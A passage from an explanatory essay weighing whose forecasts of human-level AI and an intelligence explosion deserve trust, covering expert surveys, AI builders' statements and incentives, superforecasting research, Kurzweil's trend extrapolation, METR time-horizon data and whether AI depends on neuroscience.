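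Respondents also estimated how much progress the field would have lost over the previous decade if each input had been halved in turn. They expected the largest loss from a slower fall in the cost of computing and the smallest from halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms. If they were right, adding millions of automated researchers would speed up AI less than the explosion argument suggests, unless computing power grew as well. The evidence is weak, though, because so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspected some had misunderstood the question.

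Researchers have been more doubtful that current methods will lead to human-level AI. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a panel report that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of these, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence. This result concerns only the method, although sceptics have cited it as evidence against early dates. Someone can think a new idea is necessary and still expect it to come soon.

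Some AI researchers believe that artificial general intelligence already exists or is at most five years away, and also that it needs a fundamental breakthrough. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, gives the figures. Just over 22% thought artificial general intelligence already existed, about 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, for a total of 66%. Yet 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. These shares add up to 118%, so at least 18% of the researchers must have held both views. The sample is too small to establish exact proportions for the field, but it shows that an AI builder's doubts about current methods don't reveal when that person expects artificial general intelligence.

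### The quarrel over Etzioni's poll

An earlier dispute involved a similar confusion. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, polled the Fellows of AAAI, whom the society elects for distinguished work. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when they thought we would achieve it. Eighty of the 193 Fellows replied. None expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in ten to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% said never.

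In *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity*, published in MIT Technology Review, Etzioni added the last two groups together and wrote that 92.5% of the respondents placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley AI researcher who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that the poll had asked about timing, not danger. A Fellow who feared superintelligence but expected it in forty years would have ticked "more than 25 years", and Etzioni would have counted that answer as support for his view.

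Dafoe and Russell were right about this. The same answers also show that three quarters of the respondents expected superintelligence eventually, but they don't show whether the Fellows were worried about it. Etzioni had a point about dates, since the poll offers little support for predictions of superintelligence by 2040. Both sides appealed to the authority of the same eighty people for a claim those people had not been asked to judge. Builders' opinions carry weight only on the question they answered, and a survey about arrival dates can't confirm or refute a forecast of what happens afterwards.

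### What leading builders said in 2026

The best-known builders have made bolder statements than the average survey respondent, and they contradict one another. Sam Altman wrote in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to do Nobel-level research in several fields within about two years. Demis Hassabis gave a 50% chance that AI would have the full range of human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade, and thought it might take one or two more breakthroughs. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, said that large language models would never reach humanlike intelligence.

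All four had worked at companies that build very large models, so a lack of access can't explain their disagreement. As with the disagreement between the neuroscientists Markram and Nicolelis, a reader who decides to trust the leading experts, here the builders, still has to choose among them and can't do so by job title.

Clark's essay, published in May 2026, is more useful because it gives reasons. He put the chance that an AI system could train its own successor without human help at about 60% by the end of 2028 and at 30% for 2027. He began with tests of engineering skill. CORE-Bench requires an AI to reproduce a published paper's results from its code. The best system managed about 21.5% of its hardest tasks in September 2024, and another had reached 95.5% by December 2025. Anthropic also tests how much its models can speed up a small training program. A human researcher needs four to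 eight hours to make the program four times faster. The average speed-up by Anthropic's models rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026.

Clark included evidence on the other side. When AI systems had to improve small language models by further training, the best systems' versions scored 25% to 28%, while human experts' versions scored 51%. Mathematicians used a Google model on about 700 open problems associated with Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, one of which they thought interesting. Clark also took it as a mildly bad sign that the standard example of machine insight was still the 37th move of a game played ten years earlier, with which DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, surprised experts. He gave the lower figure for 2027 because he thought AI research needs some creativity that the systems had not clearly shown. He wrote that if nobody has automated AI research by the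 end of 2028, this will have revealed a fundamental deficiency in the current technology.

Clark acknowledges that his argument has a gap between engineering and original research, and his 60% is a judgement about how soon the systems will cross it. He drew mainly on public information, so readers can form their own view, and an outsider who had read the same papers could have written most of the essay. It is therefore good evidence, but a poor example of why anyone should defer to insiders.

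In September 2026 Clark and more than twenty co-authors published a warning to governments, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The co-authors included Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Their argument updates Good's. According to GovAI's summary of the same title, only thousands of people now do frontier AI research. Because developers can copy an AI system and run the copies side by side, full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. These copies would help build better successors, which would enlarge the workforce again, and years of progress might happen in months.

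The paper is more careful than its most alarming sentences suggest. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, lists the obstacles that the co-authors thought could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion: hardware shortages, tasks that resist automation, and diminishing returns to research. They called the evidence that the loop could overcome these obstacles preliminary. The paper also draws on professions other than AI building, since its co-authors include a philosopher, Hilary Greaves, and an economist, Anton Korinek. Their expertise is relevant because whether research effort meets diminishing returns is partly an economic question.

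The paper also used measurements that only companies could have made. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its systems completed 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic has also reported finding no sustained doubling in the pace of its development because of AI, so the increase does not mean that the company now moves several times faster.

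A simple calculation shows that the two findings are compatible. Suppose a project takes 100 days of work, done one task at a time, and AI does 26 days' worth instantly. The other 74 days remain, so the project goes about 1.35 times as fast. The pace would double only if AI did half the work instantly. This is only a rough guide, because real projects run many tasks at once and AI may add work that nobody would otherwise have done. But it explains why a rapid rise in AI's share of the work need not mean an explosion. Anthropic's report on its own pace also deserves more trust than most company statements, because it makes the company's progress look less dramatic.

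### Financial interest

AI companies raise money from people who believe that powerful AI is near. Lermen (2026) quoted Pachocki's prediction of a fully automated research system by 2028, then reminded readers that statements from commercial laboratories need appropriate context.

A financial stake makes such a statement weaker evidence even when the speaker is perfectly honest, because an optimist is more likely to end up running an AI company and to keep its investors. Suppose a reader gives an early date a 30% chance, and company heads would announce that date in 90% of the cases where it is right and 80% of those where it is wrong. An announcement should then raise the reader's estimate only to about 33%. If a company head declined to endorse the date, the estimate should fall to about 18%, because that would be much more surprising from someone in that position. These numbers are invented,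 but a company head's admission of slow progress should still change a reader's estimate a good deal more than their enthusiasm, which should change it very little.

AI builders' interests don't always favour early dates. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company pursuing a different approach, and he gains if investors conclude that language models are a dead end. University researchers may have little money at stake, but they also benefit when the public thinks their subject is important. Discounting only the optimists for self-interest would therefore be arbitrary.

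Defenders of the builders reply that many builders now speak against their own interests. According to insider.gr's Greek version of a September 2026 Bloomberg article, Altman told his staff that he was open to slowing OpenAI's development, and Amodei publicly called for a slowdown and for independent evaluation of AI models. These statements are harder to explain as salesmanship than a promise of early success. But they go against the builders' interests less than they may seem to, because a slowdown that binds every company leaves each one's position roughly as it was, and a warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power.

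Resignations are stronger evidence of sincerity, because the person who speaks gives something up. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Jacob Coxon resigned publicly from Anthropic in September 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French news report, says he raised the fear that humanity could disappear before the end of the decade.

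But a sincere person may still not know. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects the estimates other insiders gave after Coxon's warning. Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if governments neither regulated AI nor coordinated a slowdown. The periods and conditions differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Even so, nobody could derive all three from the same internal evidence. They are mainly judgements about what powerful AI would do to society, and training models gives people less authority on that than on whether the next model will work.

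The profession as a whole doesn't want to slow down either. Portfolio reports that in the latest AI Impacts survey, 34% of respondents would be most optimistic about the future if AI progressed faster over the next five years, 34% if it progressed more slowly and 29% if it stayed at its current speed. The warnings are evidence that fear of AI is genuine and fairly common among builders, which contradicts the old claim that only people ignorant of the technology worry about it. But they don't make any particular date for the singularity much more credible.

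### Who enters the field and who answers

People who expect human-level AI soon have a strong reason to work on it, and people who think it is centuries away usually do something else. Suppose one graduate in five expects it soon, and these graduates are four times as likely as the rest to join the field. Half the people in the field would then expect it soon, even if working there had taught them nothing. Their agreement would look like expert judgment, but it would partly reflect who chose to join.

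The available evidence is consistent with optimists being more likely to work on general AI. In 2015, AI Impacts compared published predictions by profession and found that researchers working on general AI expected human-level AI substantially sooner than other AI researchers did. Futurists were about as optimistic as the general AI specialists. In the survey that Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, people from conferences on artificial general intelligence gave 2040 as the median year for an even chance of human-level AI, while the most-cited AI researchers gave 2050. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists selection of optimists among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

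Specialists may also be more optimistic because they know more, and a difference between groups can't separate the two explanations. It therefore makes sense to discount the level of builders' forecasts more than changes in them. A field full of optimists will give early dates in every survey, but that doesn't explain why the average date moved 13 years closer in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The second survey covered more venues, but respondents from the two original ones answered much as the others did. New recruits may account for part of the shift, but most of it probably reflects what researchers saw AI do in the year that ChatGPT came out.

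Non-response could in principle distort the survey results more than selection. In 2023, 85% of the people contacted did not take part. If half of those who answered expected high-level machine intelligence before 2047, the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%, depending on what the non-respondents thought. Only evidence about the non-respondents can narrow that range.

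In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace answers criticism of the survey with evidence about who responded. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have quit because the subject annoyed them. Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate, but they made up only around a tenth of the people contacted. Researchers with first degrees from Asia responded less often than average and, in the preprint's figures, expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the average date slightly earlier, whereas critics usually suspect that a correction would make it later.

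Those critics have worried mostly about the survey's figures on catastrophe. After newspapers summed up the 2023 results as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, Scientific American published *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Critics suspect that people alarmed about AI were more eager to take part. They are also suspicious of the survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on the dangers of AI. On the first point, Grace replied persuasively for AI Impacts that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5% for extinction or a similar disaster. On funding, she replied that money for such work was easy to find, which left little reason to please any funder, and that the team did not think much about funders when making decisions. She also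 pointed out that much of the money raised for the survey was paid to respondents to reduce non-response bias, so it would be odd to then introduce bias to please the funders.

Her evidence makes a severe distortion unlikely, but it also exposes a weakness in the case for deference. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive. This eases the fear that enthusiasts filled the sample. It also means that the average date comes mostly from people who, by their own account, had not given the question extensive thought. Grace and colleagues described their respondents as experts in AI research who might lack any general skill at forecasting, but still thought them among the people best placed to make an informed guess.

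### How much inside knowledge is worth

In *Is AI Progress Slowing Down?* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and their colleague Benedikt Ströbl made the most direct case against deferring to industry insiders, rejecting each reason for giving them extra weight. They agreed that companies have private information, such as the performance of unreleased models. But they argued that this put insiders ahead by a few months at most, because several companies were close to the state of the art and some published their models. A lead that short matters little in a forecast for three years ahead. They added that former employees who spoke out had relied mostly on the same speculation as everyone else.

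Narayanan and his colleagues also doubted that technical expertise was a good reason to trust AI builders' forecasts. Universities have plenty of it too, and in their view the rough extrapolation behind most AI forecasts doesn't require it. They thought business and social conditions matter at least as much, such as whether larger models earn back their cost or how far the public will tolerate experimental cars on the road. Engineers tend to overrate the technical side and become overconfident as a result. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who has written at length on AI forecasts, similarly compared relying on AI researchers for dates to relying on energy companies for forecasts of climate change. Narayanan and his colleagues considered the reasons for trusting builders weak, and the builders' commercial interest in saying certain things a strong reason for distrust. They also pointed to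 the builders' poor record of prediction in cases such as self-driving cars.

Their point about time is sound. Knowing about a model six months early is valuable to someone forecasting the next year and nearly worthless to someone forecasting 2045. But the point applies less well to whether AI is speeding up AI research, the question builders were debating in 2026. Answering that question requires internal records of who did what and how long it took, and nobody can recover those from a released model, however long they wait. If the 17 researchers in the study by Field and colleagues are right about companies keeping their strongest research systems to themselves, builders' lead will also grow beyond a few months.

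Technical knowledge is useful in a similarly limited way. An outsider can extrapolate the scores Clark listed, but needs some understanding of the work to see that tests with automatically checkable answers, such as making a program run faster, are unusually easy for AI to master. Clark himself warned of this when discussing the code that adapts AI programs to particular chips. Builders are more reliable when they explain what a result means than when they derive dates from it, though even their explanations can conflict, as Clark's and LeCun's do.

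AI builders' private information is a reason to defer to them only while it stays private. Chan and colleagues asked governments to place auditors inside the leading companies and require those companies to report certain figures. According to InfoCom, these include the share of research that AI has automated, the rate of progress, how companies divide their research spending, and the use of AI in high-stakes research decisions. With such reports, economists and forecasters could use the companies' measurements without having to accept company leaders' predicted dates.

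## The case for forecasters and trend extrapolation

Turning a company's measurements into a forecast takes a different skill from building the system. A forecaster must judge how often similar trends have continued, how confident to be, and how much to change a probability when news arrives. AI builders and neuroscientists get little practice at this, because their work seldom requires them to write down a probability and check it later. Weather forecasters do both every day. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, rank them among the best-calibrated professions researchers have studied. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives rain a 70% chance, it rains about 70% of the time.

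Anyone can measure forecasting skill by asking many people the same questions, recording their probabilities and scoring them once the answers are known, so the public doesn't have to take a forecaster's ability on trust or decide whether a futurist counts as a scientist. Much of a singularity forecast isn't technical. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes over whether AI will transform society depend largely on beliefs about how technology changes over long periods.

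People who make this case often treat two groups as one. Trend extrapolators, such as Kurzweil and the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Kokotajlo, choose a quantity, measure how fast it has grown and extend the trend. General forecasters answer questions on many subjects and build up a scored record. They include superforecasters and many users of Metaculus, a website that collects and scores the public's predictions. Superforecasters' accuracy is not evidence for Kurzweil's forecasts. He made his name by extending trends rather than by competing in forecasting tournaments, although others have since scored his predictions.

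### Experts against simple rules

The best-known evidence that experts are not necessarily good forecasters is a study that the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran for almost twenty years and published in 2005. He recruited 284 people whose work involved some forecasting, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, describes a typical question as offering three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert divided ten points among them according to how likely each seemed. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, report a total of about 29,000 predictions. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* reports more than 82,000, probably because the programme counted all three probabilities in each answer.

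The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. The better experts differed from the worse in their style of thinking, not in their qualifications or access to classified information. Tetlock called the worse group "hedgehogs", because they applied one big idea everywhere and were very sure of it. The better group, the "foxes", drew on many sources, changed direction often and were content to say "maybe". According to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a summary on the blog Overcoming Bias, the best foxes' predictions explained 20% of the variation in outcomes, and the worst hedgehogs' explained less than 7%.

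The success of the mechanical rule is encouraging for trend extrapolators, but the rule extended familiar political and economic conditions, whereas Kurzweil extends an exponential for decades into conditions nobody has seen. His style also looks much more like a hedgehog's than a fox's. The study is limited as evidence against specialists, since Tetlock promised the experts anonymity and offered no prize for accuracy, and he and his colleagues later acknowledged that he had not designed the study to get people's best work. It also provides little direct evidence about AI builders, because its participants were experts on politics and economics.

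### What superforecasters have shown

In 2011, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began a tournament in which five university-based groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran one of the groups, the Good Judgment Project. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on the project's first two years, which started with 2,246 volunteers and covered 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012.

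The organisers scored each forecast by the Brier rule, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, so the rule penalises confident mistakes heavily. Answering 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5 either way.

Mellers and her colleagues assigned volunteers at random to work alone or in teams, with or without about 45 minutes of training in probability. Training and teamwork both improved accuracy. After the first year, they put the top 2% in five teams of twelve. These superforecasters' scores did not fall back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if the first year's results had been luck. On questions that stayed open for at least a month, untrained people working alone scored 0.46 in the first week and 0.26 in the last, where lower is better.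 Superforecasters scored 0.25 in the first week and 0.07 in the last, so they were about as accurate at the beginning as the others were at the end. A later paper on the tournament, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, reports that they kept up this accuracy for two years, over hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics.

The group's success depended on more than individual talent. Tetlock and colleagues credit recruitment, training and better working conditions with gains of roughly 10% each, and statistical methods of combining forecasts with a further 35%. One such method moves the group's average closer to 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. This makes sense when people hold different evidence. If five people each have a separate reason to say 70%, their reasons together justify a forecast above 70%. A forecast from a single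 superforecaster quoted in a newspaper therefore lacks the benefit of combining forecasts, which helped the group win the tournament.

The tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average and never for more than 418, so a forecast for 2045 is far outside the tested range. The published comparisons were mostly between groups of volunteers and between research programmes, and only later tournaments compared superforecasters with AI specialists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also lists the lack of resolved forecasts as a basic weakness of the field, since without them nobody can check whether forecasters' probabilities for human-level AI are calibrated. The tournament is good evidence that superforecasters would do well at predicting whether an AI system will reach a given test score by next summer, but much weaker evidence that they can predict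 when machines will overtake people.

### One exponential from many S-curves

Trend extrapolators do make forecasts for 2045. Kurzweil's rest on his law of accelerating returns, which works as follows:

1. A technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off as it approaches its limits. Plotted against time, its performance makes an S.
2. As progress slows, engineers look harder for a replacement that works in a different way.
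3. The replacement builds on what came before, so its own S-curve is steeper.
4. Joined together, the S-curves form a single exponential, although no one technology grows exponentially for long.

Suppose that each technology improves a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, over twenty years and then stalls. If a successor is always ready in time, performance keeps doubling every two years. But if one successor arrives twenty years late, progress stops for twenty years, even though every technology has followed its S-curve exactly. The law therefore depends on step 2, because the shape of the curves doesn't guarantee that a replacement will arrive on time. Only the historical record can support that step, and it does so much better for some quantities than for others.

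Computing is Kurzweil's strongest example. The number of calculations a dollar buys can be measured, and it kept rising for about a century as engineers moved from mechanical devices to vacuum tubes and then to chips. But he extends the law far beyond computing. As Fisher and Severini describe it, his curve begins soon after the Big Bang, passes through the origin of life, the evolution of brains and the invention of technology, and reaches the singularity in the mid-2040s. TechTalks' *Is it time to retire futurism?*, a hostile opinion piece, objects that he lumps many separate trends into one law.

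The objection is strongest against this longer curve, because Kurzweil had to choose which events to put on it. Recent inventions are easier to remember than ancient ones, so a list of milestones tends to bunch up near the present whether or not change is accelerating. The choice of what to plot matters for ordinary technologies too. Someone plotting the speed of passenger aircraft in 1960 would have seen a steep rise, but airliners today fly no faster than they did then. TechTalks also points out that an exponential curve has no "knee", the bend where Kurzweil places the present. The apparent bend moves when the graph's scale changes.

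The American historian Henry Adams had tried something similar a century earlier. He started from the rate at which coal output doubled, proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, and later extended it to human thought. Fisher and Severini report that he expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Coal output had been growing exponentially, but that was no reason to believe thought would too.

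### From sixteen hours to a working month

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has a measure closer to what people want to know. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as the human time rises. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's "50% time horizon" as the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve predicts success half the time. The model may finish such a task much sooner than a person would.

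By May 2026 the leading model had a horizon of at least 16 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times as long, or about 3.4 doublings. Based on doubling times of four and seven months, both from METR's data, models would reach a one-month horizon in about 14 months (around July 2027) or about 24 months (spring 2028). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 but about 196 days for the whole series since 2019, so the wait is anywhere from ten to 22 months depending on how much of the past a forecaster includes.

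The starting point is uncertain too. METR warned in May that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. It has since added much longer tasks, but the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, says in the rest of its title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of the earlier data, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% whichever way it treated the human timings. But every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical skilled workers. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move the July 2027 date by about five months in either direction.

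The trend may also slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after the January figures came out, predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a large share of companies' computing. A company that uses 1% of its computing for reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold without buying more chips, but a company that already uses half can at most double it. Some doublings of the time horizon may also be easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between two and thirty minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early progress on METR's chart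 may have been easy for this reason, although Fithian found a steadier relationship between task length and difficulty outside that range.

A model that succeeds half the time on tasks with checkable answers is also far from able to do a month of somebody's job. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that the tasks it can handle there are much shorter than METR's chart suggests. He writes that the length of tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of the chart predicted. METR's newer tests give him some support. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays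 an article in MIT Technology Review.

To get from a reliable month-long horizon to a singularity, a forecaster must also assume that a system with this horizon can do AI research, including the parts that require judgement, and that self-improvement will compound. METR's chart can't show that either assumption is true. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in the AI Futures Project's August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that nobody knows how long a horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

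### How the dates have moved

In that August update, the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had shortened only slightly. Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The group considers this milestone reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that such a system would probably arrive during 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

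The main cause was a METR report on Anthropic, published five days earlier. According to Infobae's Spanish-language news report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR had spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Lifland and colleagues convert that into a 1.7-fold speed-up, which is compatible with Anthropic's earlier statement that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its pace.

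Less than three months earlier, the AI Futures Project's own model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November at under 4%, even in Kokotajlo's version. Lifland and colleagues disclosed this and looked for the error, but reached no firm conclusion about its cause. They then kept the model but discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate. The remaining futures gave a median date of February 2027. That date deserves less confidence than its precision suggests, because it comes from the few futures that were least likely under the model. Their simpler methods gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. All of these methods were meant to take account of the same recent acceleration, but their results differ by more than a year because each extends a different quantity.

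In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi also thought the METR report supported earlier dates, but he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting, and asked why they had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

Metaculus's dates have moved in the same direction over a longer period. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that forecasts tied to specific tests, like those on Metaculus, fell from about fifty years away to about five years away as of 2025. In July 2026, Metaculus listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", which also has to pass a robotics test. Each date came from more than 1,800 forecasters, but they answered before METR's report on Anthropic. Because of the robotics test,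 someone could expect AI to take over research in 2027 and still accept the 2032 date. Metaculus can score its users on the many questions that have already closed, but it can't score them on these two until the questions are resolved.

### Borrowing what specialists know

Defenders of general forecasters argue that they don't need to understand AI themselves, because they can read people who do. This approach seems to work in politics. Gardner and Tetlock hold that extra knowledge stops improving accuracy much surprisingly early, at about the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper, and that doctorates and professorships add almost nothing beyond that.

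Quartz's *Some people really are better at predicting the future* reports that the best forecasters in the IARPA tournament scored high on political knowledge as well as on reasoning. In Tetlock's earlier study, foxes predicted better inside their own field than outside it, as one would expect if knowledge helps, but hedgehogs did worse in theirs, perhaps because they had more facts they could make fit their big idea. A forecaster who relies on a specialist therefore has to find one who knows the subject and isn't misled by that knowledge.

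In a political forecasting tournament, results come in every few months, so forecasters can learn which sources to rely on. They can't learn this way about the date human-level AI will arrive. They can see which specialists correctly predict next year's test scores, but LeCun and Clark could agree about every score and still disagree about whether language models will ever invent anything. Forecasters hoped to rely on specialists' knowledge, but to choose between these two they must understand enough of the argument to judge it themselves.

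Averaging the specialists' forecasts avoids having to choose between them, and it works well when their mistakes are independent. But in November 2026 many forecasters changed their dates because of the same METR report, and Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, saying it could help competitors. Forecasters outside the company could check METR's arithmetic against the published figures, but they had to trust METR for the rest, and METR's researchers had needed Anthropic's permission to see the evidence.

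## Does human-level AI depend on understanding the brain?

Slow progress in neuroscience makes human-level AI less likely by a given date only to the extent that building it requires understanding the brain. Allen and Greaves, Linden, and Loeb gave good reasons to think that this understanding will take a long time, so a forecaster weighing a neuroscientist's doubts against an AI builder's confidence needs to know how much AI depends on it.

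Let w be the probability that nobody can build human-level AI without understanding the brain. The chance of having it by a given date is then:

P(AI by the date) = w × P(by the brain route) + (1 − w) × P(by another route)

Suppose someone accepts the neuroscientists' pessimism and gives the brain route a 5% chance of succeeding in time, against 40% for the other route. If w, the weight on the brain route, is 0.9, the forecast is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40%, or 8.5%. If w is 0.2, it is 33%. Two people could therefore agree about neuroscience and engineering, yet one could think human-level AI almost four times as likely as the other does. A discovery about neurons that cut the 5% to zero would lower the first forecast from 8.5% to 4% and the second from 33% to 32%.

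The value of w also depends on what counts as human-level AI. The AI Impacts survey's definition covers every task, including physical work, while Good's intelligence explosion requires only a machine that can design better machines. Someone could reasonably think that building a household robot requires brain science but building an automated AI researcher doesn't.

Even a high w supports a late date only if AI needs a great deal of understanding that scientists don't yet have. Suppose AI needs just one more good idea from neuroscience, and there is a 30% chance that someone will find and use it in time. With w at 0.9, the forecast is 31%, close to that of the person who thought brain science was probably unnecessary.

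### Progress without a theory of cognition

In 2015, AI Impacts assessed Allen and Greaves's essay and noted that settling the matter would require comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI. There is still no such measure for understanding the brain, but there are now many for AI, two of which rose steeply in 2025 and 2026.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of them. In *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. Epoch had corrected and shortened the set between the two results, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections could explain only part of such a large rise.

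ARC-AGI-3 tests players on unfamiliar games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, it reported a best AI score of 0.5%. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

AI builders got these results without first having a theory of human cognition. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) write in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that nearly all of the industry's investment goes into one approach, transformers trained on massive fixed datasets. They regret this because they want AI to draw more on neuroscience, which makes them credible sources on how little it currently does.

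The scores don't show that the same approach will reach human-level AI. Both tests take place on a screen and have definite right outcomes, so a system could do well on them and still be unable to choose a worthwhile research problem or repair a pipe. Fast progress so far also doesn't rule out a later obstacle that only an idea from neuroscience would remove.

Even so, these results should lower the w of someone who started out sure that AI needs brain science. Suppose their w was 0.9, and such results are five times as likely if AI doesn't need an understanding of the brain as if it does. The odds in favour of needing it fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 5, and w falls to about 0.64. With the earlier chances of 5% and 40%, the forecast rises from 8.5% to about 17.5%. The factor of five is invented, and someone who thinks test scores are weak evidence of general intelligence would use a smaller one.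 But to keep w at 0.9, they would have to believe the results were equally likely either way, and few people who doubted the current approach predicted such scores.

### What brains do that machines don't

The first argument for a higher w is historical. Zador and colleagues trace the major advances in AI back to neuroscience. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled the neuron as a logic gate, and Frank Rosenblatt turned the model into a machine that could learn. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel worked out how the visual cortex analyses a scene in stages. Kunihiko Fukushima and later LeCun imitated those stages in convolutional networks, which were long the standard design for recognising images. Zador and colleagues also credit neuroscience with attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer give more weight to the relevant parts of its input.

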